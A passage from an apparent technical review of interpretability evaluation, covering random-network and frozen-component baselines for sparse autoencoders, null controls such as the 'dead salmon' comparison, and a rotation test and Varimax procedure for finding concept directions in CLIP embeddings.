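| Frozen decoder | 0.57, 0.56, 0.43 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.55, 0.49, 0.49 |
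| Frozen encoder | 0.48, 0.56, 0.42 | 0.64, 0.72, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.49, 0.49 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

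The soft-frozen decoder is also not very random. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by 37 degrees. Nearly all random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are close to perpendicular to any given feature, and turning one by 37 degrees toward the feature raises its cosine with that feature to about 0.6. Without turning, the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that an arbitrary feature is within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but a direction with a cosine of 0.6 could still rank real examples of a concept highest.

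They also tightened the limit for Gemma layer 12. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.69, while editing was still 0.68 and probing 0.64. They take this stability as evidence that the scores provide little information about the learned directions. However, editing fell to about 0.55 when the directions could not move, which suggests that small learned adjustments contribute substantially to editing.

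The strictly frozen baselines are clearly worse than the fully trained SAEs at reconstruction in all three layers, but at editing they are far behind only in Gemma layer 12. The small gaps elsewhere are weak evidence that the baselines edit well, because an edit that changes nothing fails the first half of the task and passes the second, for a score of about 0.5. One frozen JumpReLU baseline on Llama scored 0.485 on editing, despite an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing score at the chance level of 0.500. The fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.527, so the baselines come close in that layer mainly because the trained SAE can hardly edit anything. In Gemma layer 12, where editing works, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05.

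For auto-interpretability and probing, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline. Both scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the other two baselines still train the encoder. With a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the mean for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. It is unsurprising that some random directions score well, since their top examples can share a theme. For probing, the best of 73,728 random activation patterns will also match many attributes fairly well by chance. In Gemma layer 12, the frozen encoder scored 0.64, about three fifths of the way from chance to the trained SAE's 0.72.

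Across all layers and baselines, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match the trained SAEs, but a good score on any of these measures means little without a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, using several seeds where possible, and considering the gap on each score separately.

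### Language models with random weights

Freezing parts of an SAE tests what the SAE learned, but its embeddings still come from a trained network. Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random networks tests whether the network's training matters. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Besides the trained models, they tested four alternatives:

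- **Re-randomised, including embeddings:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings:** The layers are random, but each token keeps its trained input vector.
- **Step 0:** The model has the weights it started with, before any training.
- **Gaussian-input control:** The trained layers receive a new random vector each time a token appears, so the same word has a different vector at every occurrence.

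Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, based on each latent's top examples. In the main test, called fuzzing, the language model predicts whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

The Gaussian-input control scored near chance, while the randomised models often scored close to the trained ones. The gap between trained and randomised models was narrower in larger models. Explained variance followed a similar pattern and was often far lower for the control. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the two model sizes that Heap and colleagues checked.

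Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract latents, so they measured how many different tokens activate each one. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

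For example, one latent from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to "trainers" when the word means tennis coaches, simulation equipment or running shoes. It seems to detect the word regardless of its meaning. Another, from layer 20 of a re-randomised model, responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority, so even a latent with a very simple pattern can get the wrong description.

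High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the Gaussian-input control has high entropy too. Its latents respond to many tokens with no pattern a description can capture. The trained model differs in having a group of latents with both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. These latents respond to many different words that fit one description. In the randomised models, latents that respond to more tokens generally have worse scores. Averaging over all latents hides this difference.

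*SAE* evaluations often replace a network's activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token. This is meaningless for a random network, whose predictions are very poor either way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several other scores on labelled images of birds and everyday scenes, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. CKNNA, which measures whether two representations place the same inputs close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Two scores that match latents to annotated concepts, and TAPAScore, were lower for both controls, as they should be. Labels therefore seem to help, but they limit the evaluation to concepts that have already been annotated.

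### Real in the text, but not learned

A single matrix multiplication shows how a random network can preserve structure in its input. Suppose an input vector x is a combination of sparse features, x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the feature directions, z says how much of each feature is present, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions are different, but the sparse coefficients in z are the same. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore recover a feature that was already present in x, even though W is untrained. In a language model, even random embeddings give every occurrence of "Stark" the same vector, so the word is a sparse feature from the start.

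Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which may make activations sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed data through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with fewer or weaker active latents than they needed for the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They do not settle how much of their main result comes from the architecture rather than from structure in the text. The near-chance scores for the Gaussian-input control suggest that sparsity from the architecture is not enough to make latents easy to describe. But that control used trained layers, so it does not cleanly separate the two explanations.

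Dictionary size is at best part of the reason larger random models look more interpretable. The SAE for the largest Pythia model had 262,144 latents, about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, whereas the SAE for the smallest had 32,768. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents become more specific as SAEs grow. But on the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only two latents per dimension had similar auto-interpretability scores.

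A latent that tracks "Stark" in a random network reflects a real pattern in the text and becomes a spurious concept only when a researcher attributes it to the network's training. The result also does not show that latents in a trained network are unlearned, and Heap and colleagues explicitly avoid this conclusion. A trained network could have as many high-scoring latents as a random one and use them to represent concepts that are far more abstract.

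Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could separate trained from random single-layer language models by their auto-interpretability scores, which agrees with the wider gap in the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that play board games and extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute this to the data. In language, a meaningful concept often corresponds to a rare word, so sparse structure in the input already reflects meaning. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on how several pieces are arranged and need not be sparse in the input. If this explanation is right, trained networks are much harder to distinguish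 from random controls on text than on chess, and researchers working with other kinds of data would have to find out which case applies.

Auto-interpretability scores also depend heavily on sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary dense language models with ones that limit how many neurons can be active at once, using a version of the score for which chance is 0.50. Neurons in the sparse model scored 0.87, while those in a dense model of the same width scored 0.67. Both models were trained, so the difference does not come from training itself. A rare, specific pattern is easier to describe, whether or not the network learned it.

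### Choosing the alternative

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because they had tested very many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system contains no relevant mechanism. In its first example, some principal components of the activations of BERT, a language model, correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05 even though the model's weights are random.

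Correcting for the number of tests would remove this example, as it does for the salmon. The harder cases are effects much larger than chance would produce but no larger than those found in a random network. The paper therefore recommends using the output of random networks as the null hypothesis. A researcher repeats the entire analysis on many randomised networks and calculates the p-value in the same way as for simulated datasets.

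In the first of three experiments, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of trained BERT. They did much better than random guessing at every layer, but were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the network. This does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies did grow in the later layers. In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, and those on trained BERT were significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings, and random layers preserve it, so the paper suggests measuring how much the trained network adds.

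The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained layers. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random copies. This supports the claim that the layers add spatial information. It is not evidence against the claim that the network as a whole learned geography, because the embeddings were also trained.

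A null control should therefore remove exactly what the claim is about and keep everything else that could produce the result. If it removes too much, almost any pattern will beat it. The latents from Heap and colleagues' random models easily beat the Gaussian-input control, which is evidence of regularities in the text, not of learning. If the control removes too little, it can reproduce a pattern that training created, as the trained embeddings do for geography.

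The comparison also depends on how the weights are randomised. On several scores, Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomised networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 networks did. They suspect this is because re-randomising preserved the size of the trained weights. If so, part of the difference between a trained network and its step-0 version may reflect the size of the weights rather than what the network learned.

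*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other alternatives. Reinitialising a single block of the network tests that block's contribution. Partly trained checkpoints can show when a pattern appeared. Shuffling labels tests whether a component is related to them. A researcher can also apply the same random rotation to every embedding, which preserves all distances and angles but mixes the individual entries. This helps test claims about single neurons, but it is nearly useless for SVD, which would return the same components in rotated form with identical loadings. For an image model such as CLIP, white-noise images serve a similar purpose to the Gaussian-input control.

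The p-value is valid for any number B of null runs, but it cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on models with deliberately implanted quirks, had only seven control scores for each of its SAE thresholds. A simple count could not have given a p-value below 1/8, so the paper fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven scores and used its 95th percentile as the threshold. Some thresholds ended up above every control score and others below several, which the paper acknowledges as a sign of imprecision.

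Sampling more latents from one random network is no substitute for running the method on more random networks. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from an SAE trained on a single random network, which gives a good estimate of that network's average but only one draw from the null distribution. More draws take little compute for SVD, but for SAEs a researcher has to train a new one on each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on one high-end processor, so 19 null runs at that scale would take more than nine days.

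Each rerun also has to redo every choice that affected the original result. If a researcher tried several dictionary sizes and reported the most interpretable latents from the best one, they have to run the same search on the null network. Otherwise, only the real network's results benefit from the selection.

The table below lists each control with the claim it can refute. On synthetic data, the method fails if it misses the known features. For the other controls, the claim is doubtful if the control scores about as well as the real run.

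| Control | What it preserves | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with known features | The method and its settings | The method recovers the true features of data like this |
| Frozen decoder | Real embeddings and a trained encoder | The score depends on learned decoder directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The same, plus limited learning of directions | The score requires directions far from their random start |
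| Frozen encoder | Real embeddings and a trained decoder | The score depends on learned activation patterns |
| Network with all weights random | The text, the architecture and a consistent vector for each token | The network learned the pattern |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Everything the embeddings learned | The layers above the embeddings added the pattern |
| One block reinitialised | The rest of the trained network | The pattern depends on what that block learned |
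| Partly trained checkpoint | Training up to that point | Later training produced the pattern |
| New Gaussian vector for every token | The trained layers | The pattern reflects regularities in the text |
| Shuffled labels | The embeddings and the frequency of each label | The component is related to the label |
| One random rotation of all embeddings | Distances and angles between embeddings | Individual entries of the embedding are meaningful |

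## Testing whether the embeddings contain directional structure

Zhao and colleagues build a null from the embeddings themselves, whereas most null controls need a second dataset or a second network. Their test, which appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, checks whether the embeddings are distributed differently along some directions than others. A concept such as "dog" should create a distinct direction, because the embeddings of dog pictures extend along it and those of other pictures don't. This structure is rotation-sensitive, meaning that rotating the data would change it. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction has no such structure.

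### Why the test uses singular vectors

SVD factors the embedding matrix as A = UDVᵀ. The columns of V are the component directions, and the diagonal entries of D are their strengths. Each row of U contains one input's loadings divided by those strengths, so all columns of U have the same length, regardless of how much variance their components explain.

We divide each coordinate by its standard deviation because unequal variances can look like directional structure. Suppose the embeddings are Gaussian noise in two dimensions, with variance 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. In a large sample, the maximum Varimax value is about 164. If we rotate each embedding by its own random angle, which removes any preferred direction, the value falls to about 148. A test on the raw embeddings would falsely detect structure from this difference, which is due only to the unequal variances. After the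 division, the value is about 4 both before and after the rotations.

Tests on raw entries can also miss structure. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) measured excess kurtosis in CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of 5,000 photographs. It averaged 0.02 for the raw entries, close to the Gaussian value of 0, but 0.54 along the principal axes. Most of the excess was in low-variance directions, which contribute little to any single entry.

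Zhao and colleagues drop the first column of U because its loadings are nearly the same for every image. The loadings are so similar because CLIP's image embeddings are centered far from the origin. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the average image embedding of ViT-B/32 is 0.94 times as far from the origin as a typical embedding is from that average. The average therefore accounts for 0.94²/(1 + 0.94²), or 47%, of the mean squared length, and the first component mostly represents it. If Zhao and colleagues kept this column, all the rows would share a large offset in one direction, and the test would reject the null hypothesis for that reason alone. Subtracting the average before the SVD would also remove the offset.

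### Steps and statistics

The full procedure is:

1. Compute the SVD of the embeddings and drop the first column of U.
2. Keep the next k columns.
3. Compute a statistic that measures directional structure.
4. Multiply each row by its own random rotation and recompute the statistic. This gives one null sample.
5. Repeat step 4 many times and calculate the p-value from the share of null samples that score at least as high as the real data.

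A random rotation could turn the row (3, 0) into (0, −3) or (2.1, 2.1). Its direction becomes arbitrary, but its length is still 3 (up to rounding). The null samples therefore have the same row lengths as the data, and a few unusually long rows do not by themselves count as directional structure. Each row needs its own rotation, because applying a single rotation to all rows would leave any clusters intact and the best Varimax value unchanged.

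Zhao and colleagues compute two statistics, the average absolute excess kurtosis of the k columns and the highest Varimax value that any rotation of the columns can reach. Rohe and Zeng (2020) show in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that sparse loadings have high kurtosis, so both statistics should be high when the embeddings contain rare, strong concepts.

The kurtosis statistic depends on the axes that SVD returns. Suppose two independent concepts have equal variance and an excess kurtosis of 24 each. SVD may return two even mixtures of them, each with an excess of only 12. An even mixture of 50 such concepts has an excess of about 0.5. The Varimax statistic avoids this problem because it searches over rotations and can undo the mixing.

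But only directions with high kurtosis raise the Varimax statistic, and some concepts have low kurtosis. Zhao and colleagues' example of a rotation-sensitive distribution consists of two equally common Gaussian clusters. If their centres are two standard deviations apart, the excess kurtosis along the line between them is −0.5. Varimax can spread this direction over 50 columns, where it changes the total by about 0.01, while noise changes the total by about 0.35 at any fixed rotation. The kurtosis statistic is more likely to detect the direction, provided SVD isolates it. With 10,000 embeddings and k = 50, that statistic would be about two standard deviations above its average for noise. A concept that divides the data evenly, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, could therefore have almost no effect on the Varimax statistic even if it is obvious to a person.

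### Results on noise and photographs

Zhao and colleagues ran the test on images from the ImageNet validation set and on two kinds of noise. The first was 10,000 vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the second was the CLIP embeddings of 10,000 images with independent Gaussian pixels.

| Data | Kurtosis | Varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Noise vectors | p = 0.55 | p = 0.60 |
| White-noise images | p = 0.62 | p = 0.81 |
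| ImageNet pictures | Clear rejection | Clear rejection |

For ImageNet, the preprint plots the observed statistics well outside the null distributions but gives no p-values. Its main text says the model is ViT-L/14, while the appendix describing the experiment says ViT-B/32 and gives an embedding size of 512. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall result, but anyone trying to reproduce the p-values would have to try both models.

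Four p-values above 0.05 on noise are weak evidence that the method is valid, though Zhao and colleagues say they confirm it. A valid test rejects noise 5% of the time at that level. If this one wrongly rejected 20% of the time, four independent runs would all pass with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The four results are also not independent, because the two statistics use the same data. Running the test on several hundred noise datasets and counting the rejections would be a much better check.

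The white-noise images are also an easy case. Each contains 150,528 independent pixel values, and a network that combines so many of them may well produce nearly Gaussian embeddings. The result does not show how the test performs on structured variation, such as changes in lighting or camera angle.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the noise tests with different values of k and five random seeds. For noise vectors, the p-values varied around 0.5 with no trend, as they should. For white-noise images, the p-values rose with k. Zhao and colleagues expected this because later columns may add noise and make structure harder to detect. In the two-cluster example, the kurtosis statistic would be 2.2 standard deviations above the null average at k = 50 but only 0.7 at k = 500. This happens because one direction's contribution to the average shrinks as 1/k, while the average's random spread shrinks more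 slowly, as 1/√k.

If this explanation is right, the leading components of the white-noise images have some faint structure, because power can't fall for data with no structure and the p-values would not be expected to rise. But tests at neighbouring values of k use mostly the same columns, so their p-values could also drift together by chance.

### Choosing the number of components

Parallel analysis is a common way to choose k. Horn proposed it in 1965, and Buja and Eyuboglu popularised a permutation version in 1992, according to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026). A researcher subtracts the average and then shuffles each column of the embedding matrix separately, which preserves each column's distribution but removes the relationships between columns. The researcher keeps the first component if its singular value is higher than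 the largest one in the shuffled data, then compares the second with the second largest, and stops at the first failure. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the default as 19 shuffles, with a component kept only if its singular value is higher than the matching one in every shuffle, which happens by chance one time in 20.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a small example using AI models' scores on six benchmarks. An old rule keeps every component whose variance is above 1, the average for standardised scores. This rule would have kept the second component, which had a variance of 1.49. Parallel analysis rejected it because its variance was below 1.92, the level that the second component exceeded in 5% of shuffled datasets.

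The alternative is the random-matrix threshold described earlier, which is about 1.50 for 10,000 embeddings with 512 dimensions and noise of variance 1. The two methods give almost the same cutoff when the noise is independent and equally strong in every entry, but they differ when its strength varies across entries. If one entry contains independent noise with variance 5, it produces a component with a variance of about 5, well above the threshold. Shuffling preserves the entry's variance, so the shuffled data have an equally strong component and parallel analysis usually rejects the original one. This is an advantage with CLIP embeddings, where Levi and Gilboa found that some entries vary considerably more than others.

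*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that in certain high-dimensional models, parallel analysis selects the large components but misses smaller ones, a weakness known as shadowing. Suppose a strong concept accounts for half of the total variance and affects all 512 entries equally. Shuffling makes its variance look like noise, which doubles the noise level and raises the cutoff from 1.50 to 3.0. A second concept with θ = 1, whose component has a sample variance of about 2.1, then falls below the cutoff, even though SVD on 10,000 embeddings estimates its direction well, with a cosine of 0.95 to the true direction.

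One remedy is to remove each strong component before testing the next. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* reports that improved versions of parallel analysis, including one that does this, are still sensitive to large signals. The random-matrix threshold avoids this problem if the noise level is known, but estimating the noise from the average variance of all the entries would double the cutoff in the same way.

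Neither method separates correlated noise from concepts. If lighting changes many entries together, both methods will keep it. Parallel analysis also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the embeddings to their principal axes makes the columns uncorrelated, so shuffling leaves the singular values almost unchanged and few components, if any, pass. The coordinates of a CLIP embedding are somewhat arbitrary, so the resulting k is hard to treat as a property of the network.

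The number of embeddings, n, also limits the number of components, k. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) finds that Varimax needs n to be at least on the order of k² to recover the right rotation, even when the concepts meet its other conditions. For 10,000 embeddings, this suggests a limit of around 100 components, though the bound omits constants and logarithmic factors.

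It seems best to use both methods to find a plausible range, then report the rotation test across that range. Picking the k with the lowest p-value would invalidate that p-value, and so would running both statistics and reporting only the better one.

### How exact the guarantee is

Zhao and colleagues prove that the resampling is exact if the rows are independent draws from one distribution and that distribution stays the same under any rotation. The randomly rotated data then have the same distribution as the original data, so any statistic gives a valid p-value.

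The rows of U do not meet the first condition, even when the embeddings are pure noise. SVD gives every column of U unit length and makes the columns perpendicular to each other, so a large value in one row limits how large the other values in that column can be. The rotated samples do not have this constraint. The guarantee is therefore only approximate for the matrix that Zhao and colleagues test.

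The error should be small when n is much larger than k. Excess kurtosis divides by the column's own variance, so the column's length doesn't affect it. For the Varimax statistic, scaled so that each column of U has variance 1, losing the constraint lowers the null values by at most about 2k/n. With k = 50 components and n = 10,000 embeddings, that is 0.01 on a score of at least 100.

The constraint can also hide structure. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured the correlation between an embedding's length after whitening (rescaling to equal variance in every direction) and its alignment with the strongest principal axis. The correlation was −0.45 when they took the axes and variances from one half of the photographs and tested the other half, but it almost disappeared when they used the same photographs for both. The rotation test computes its SVD from the same embeddings it tests, so it could miss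 such effects.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a shortcut that replaces the resampling with a normal distribution. For this they need the variance of the kurtosis of one column of noise, and the preprint's proof gives 33/n. The moments in the same proof lead to a different answer. If u₁, …, uₙ are the entries of a random column of length one, and Q = n(n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6), then

E[uᵢ⁴] = 3/(n(n + 2)), E[uᵢ⁸] = 105/Q, E[uᵢ⁴uⱼ⁴] = 9/Q for i ≠ j

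The kurtosis is nΣuᵢ⁴. Its variance is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

n²[105n/Q + 9n(n − 1)/Q − 9/(n + 2)²] = 24n²(n − 1) / ((n + 2)²(n + 4)(n + 6)) ≈ 24/n

This agrees with the usual large-sample variance for the kurtosis of Gaussian data. The proof subtracts the squared mean of uᵢ⁴ n(n − 1) times instead of n² times, which adds about 9/n.

Using 33/n would make the standard error 17% too large, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject only about 2% of noise datasets instead of 5%. The shortcut also does not describe the statistic in the test, because it averages the kurtosis values without taking absolute values. A component with an excess of 1 would therefore cancel one with an excess of −1. Neither problem affects the p-values Zhao and colleagues report, because those come from resampling.

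### What can cause a rejection

A rejection is evidence that something about the k columns depends on direction, but a single column can cause it. For example, if one of 50 columns contains a concept that is present in 1% of inputs and has an excess kurtosis of about 24, and the other 49 are pure noise, the average absolute excess kurtosis is about 0.52. In the null samples for 10,000 embeddings, it is about 0.05. The test would reject decisively, but Varimax would return 50 components, 49 of them noise.

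The column responsible for a significant result may not contain a concept. If one corrupted picture has a loading 20 standard deviations from the average, it adds about 16 to the kurtosis of its component. Rotating the picture's row spreads that loading over all the columns, so the increase almost disappears in the null samples. Repeating the test without the most extreme inputs can detect this problem and takes little compute.

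As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not handle structured noise. A watermark on 1% of pictures could produce the same kurtosis as a rare animal. The random walks described earlier are another example, because they contain no concepts but their loadings follow cosine waves, which have an excess kurtosis of −1.5. With 50 such components, the null samples would have an excess kurtosis of only about −0.09. The independence condition fails in the random-walk data as well as in U, because neighbouring embeddings resemble each other. Frames from one video or tokens from one document could therefore cause a rejection even if each embedding on its own had no preferred direction.

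A subtler case comes from the lengths of the embeddings. In the encoders that Ahnouch and Elaachak studied, the loadings on the weaker components tend to grow and shrink together, and they are larger for pictures unlike the rest of the dataset. For CLIP ViT-L/14, this begins after roughly the first 95 components, which account for 66% of the variance.

In a simplified version with 190 components, the first 95 are ordinary Gaussian noise. The other 95 are also Gaussian, but their shared variance changes from picture to picture, with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.137, the value that Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate. The average excess kurtosis is then about 0.2. Random rotation spreads the changing part over all 190 columns and lowers the average to about 0.1. With 10,000 embeddings, this gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the test rejects. But all directions within each group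 are alike, so Varimax has no individual concepts to find. Keeping only the first 95 components would remove the effect in this example, which is another reason not to choose a very large k.

### Whether isotropy is a sensible null for CLIP

Levi and Gilboa show that CLIP's raw embeddings are far from isotropic. Image embeddings lie near the surface of an ellipsoid that is off-centre, stretched and tilted relative to the coordinate axes, and caption embeddings lie near a separate ellipsoid. Testing the raw embeddings for isotropy would therefore be pointless.

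The rotation test uses a broader null. Dropping the first component largely removes the offset, the singular vectors remove the stretching and tilt, and the null samples keep the row lengths. The test would therefore not reject a symmetric ellipsoidal cloud, whatever its row lengths, so the geometry that Levi and Gilboa describe is not enough by itself to cause a rejection. This holds only if images and captions are tested separately. Two entries of the ViT-B/32 embedding are enough to separate Levi and Gilboa's images from their captions perfectly, so pooling images and captions would create two clusters, which could cause a rejection even if there were no concept within either group.

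Ahnouch and Elaachak tested whether CLIP fits this broader null by building two artificial versions of their photograph embeddings with the same mean and covariance as the real data. One was Gaussian. The other paired the lengths of the whitened real embeddings with random directions, which is very close to what the rotation test does.

| Embeddings | Excess kurtosis along principal axes | Correlation of length with alignment to the first axis |
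|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.54 | −0.45 |
| Gaussian copy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy with real lengths and random directions | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Differences in the embeddings' lengths explain nearly half of the excess kurtosis, which the rotation test correctly discounts, and the rest depends on direction. All six encoders that Ahnouch and Elaachak tested departed from the null by at least eight standard deviations. DINOv2, one of the six, was trained on images alone, so the result does not depend on training with captions. These measurements cover all the dimensions, whereas Zhao and colleagues keep only the leading k. Even so, the measurements suggest that the test will usually reject the null for a trained image encoder if the sample is large enough.

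The rejection for ImageNet is therefore not very surprising. The validation set contains 50 pictures from each of 1,000 classes, so any encoder that places similar pictures together is likely to produce clusters. An untrained encoder might also do this to some extent. Zhao and colleagues' controls change the input rather than the network, so showing that training created the structure requires the random-network comparison described earlier.

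For a trained encoder, the size of the departure from the null is more informative than the p-value. A researcher could report the observed statistic beside its average in the null samples, for each k and with the most extreme inputs removed. Artificial copies like those of Ahnouch and Elaachak would make a better null than rotating the rows of U. Each copy goes through its own SVD, so its singular vectors have the same constraints as the real ones, which removes the need for the approximation in Zhao and colleagues' guarantee. Generating the copies still requires estimating the covariance from the data, so this null is not exact either.

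## Extracting concepts by rotation, and when the guarantee holds

The rotation test can show that embeddings have privileged directions, but it doesn't identify them. Zhao and colleagues find these directions with Varimax and prove that it identifies the true concepts under three conditions. The procedure also relies on assumptions that those conditions don't include. When these assumptions fail, rotation can turn a correct set of components into a wrong one.

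### From factor analysis to CLIP

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1930s. Thurstone wanted to break test scores down into a few meaningful abilities, but any rotation of the abilities fits the scores equally well. He proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the most entries at zero, which he called simple structure, and recalled "a storm of protest from the statisticians". In 1956, Anderson and Rubin made the objection precise by proving that all rotations fit equally well if the abilities are Gaussian. Thurstone chose his rotations by hand and judgement, but Kaiser's Varimax, published in 1958, allowed a computer to do this.

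Rohe and Zeng answer the objection in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. They use Maxwell's 1860 result that independent variables look the same after every rotation only if they are Gaussian. For any other distribution, the data contain some information about the right rotation. They also prove that a variable that equals zero more than five sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian, so Thurstone was also looking for non-Gaussian components when he looked for zeros.

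Thurstone always plotted each pair of components against each other before interpreting a result. If most points lie near zero or along two streaks, and the streaks line up with the axes, the rotation is convincing. A round cloud gives no reason to prefer one rotation over another. Zhao and colleagues' plots show streaks for the CLIP embeddings of ImageNet pictures and a round cloud for white-noise images.

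### The procedure

Zhao and colleagues extract and name concepts in five steps:

1. Scale the embedding matrix A. Divide each row by the square root of its sum plus the average row sum, and do the same for the columns.
2. Compute the SVD of the scaled matrix, UDVᵀ, and keep k components.
3. Find the rotation R that maximises the Varimax score of UD.
4. Take UDR as the loadings and VR as the dictionary.
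5. Name each component from the pictures with the highest loadings and from the captions whose embeddings score highest along its direction.

The scaling comes from spectral clustering, which groups the items in a dataset by their singular vectors. Rohe and Zeng applied it to a table of 300,000 New York Times articles and the words in them, whose row and column sums differed by several orders of magnitude. The scaling helps stop a few unusual rows from dominating a component, though Rohe and Zeng still discarded 12 of their 50 components because a few rows dominated them.

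The scaling formula can fail on embeddings because their entries, unlike word counts, are often negative. If a column's entries average −0.03 and the average over all columns is 0.001, the formula requires the square root of a negative number, so anyone reproducing the method would have to change or skip this step. The scaling also changes the coordinates, so components that are perpendicular in the scaled space are generally not perpendicular in CLIP's own space, where step 5 compares them with unscaled captions.

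Varimax does not determine the sign of each component, so the top pictures and captions could come from either end. Rohe and Zeng choose the sign that makes the loadings skew towards positive values. This is sensible for a rare concept, because the few inputs that contain it then have large positive loadings.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Z contains the true loadings, and SVD returns them after some unknown rotation, as ZR̃ᵀ. Zhao and colleagues prove that the rotations with the highest expected Varimax score are

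argmax E[v(R, ZR̃ᵀ)] = {R̃P}

where v is the Varimax score and P can only reorder components or flip their signs. Applying R̃P to the rotated loadings gives ZR̃ᵀR̃P = ZP, the true loadings apart from order and sign. The theorem has three conditions:

- The inputs are independent draws from one distribution.
- The loadings of different concepts are independent of each other.
- Each concept's loadings have a kurtosis above 3.

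Rohe and Zeng's earlier version also requires every concept to have the same variance, which Zhao and colleagues drop.

The first condition is the least restrictive. The expected fourth power of a loading depends only on the distribution of a single input, so mild dependence between inputs mainly reduces the effective sample size. For example, ten nearly identical camera-trap frames of the same deer supply little more information than one.

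The theorem also relies on assumptions that are not on the list. SVD returns a pure rotation of the loadings only if the concept directions are perpendicular and there is no noise. The proof also subtracts the mean from the loadings, but the procedure has no centring step. This matters for CLIP because its embeddings lie far from the origin. If a component has mean m, its Varimax score includes the term 4m² times its variance, so Varimax can raise the score by combining the common offset with a high-variance direction, whatever the concepts are. Subtracting the average embedding first removes this term.

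This is an identifiability result, so it says nothing about how close a finite sample comes.

### Why rotation finds rare concepts

The argument is easiest to follow with two independent concepts whose loadings, z₁ and z₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by an angle t gives two components:

x = z₁ cos t + z₂ sin t
w = −z₁ sin t + z₂ cos t

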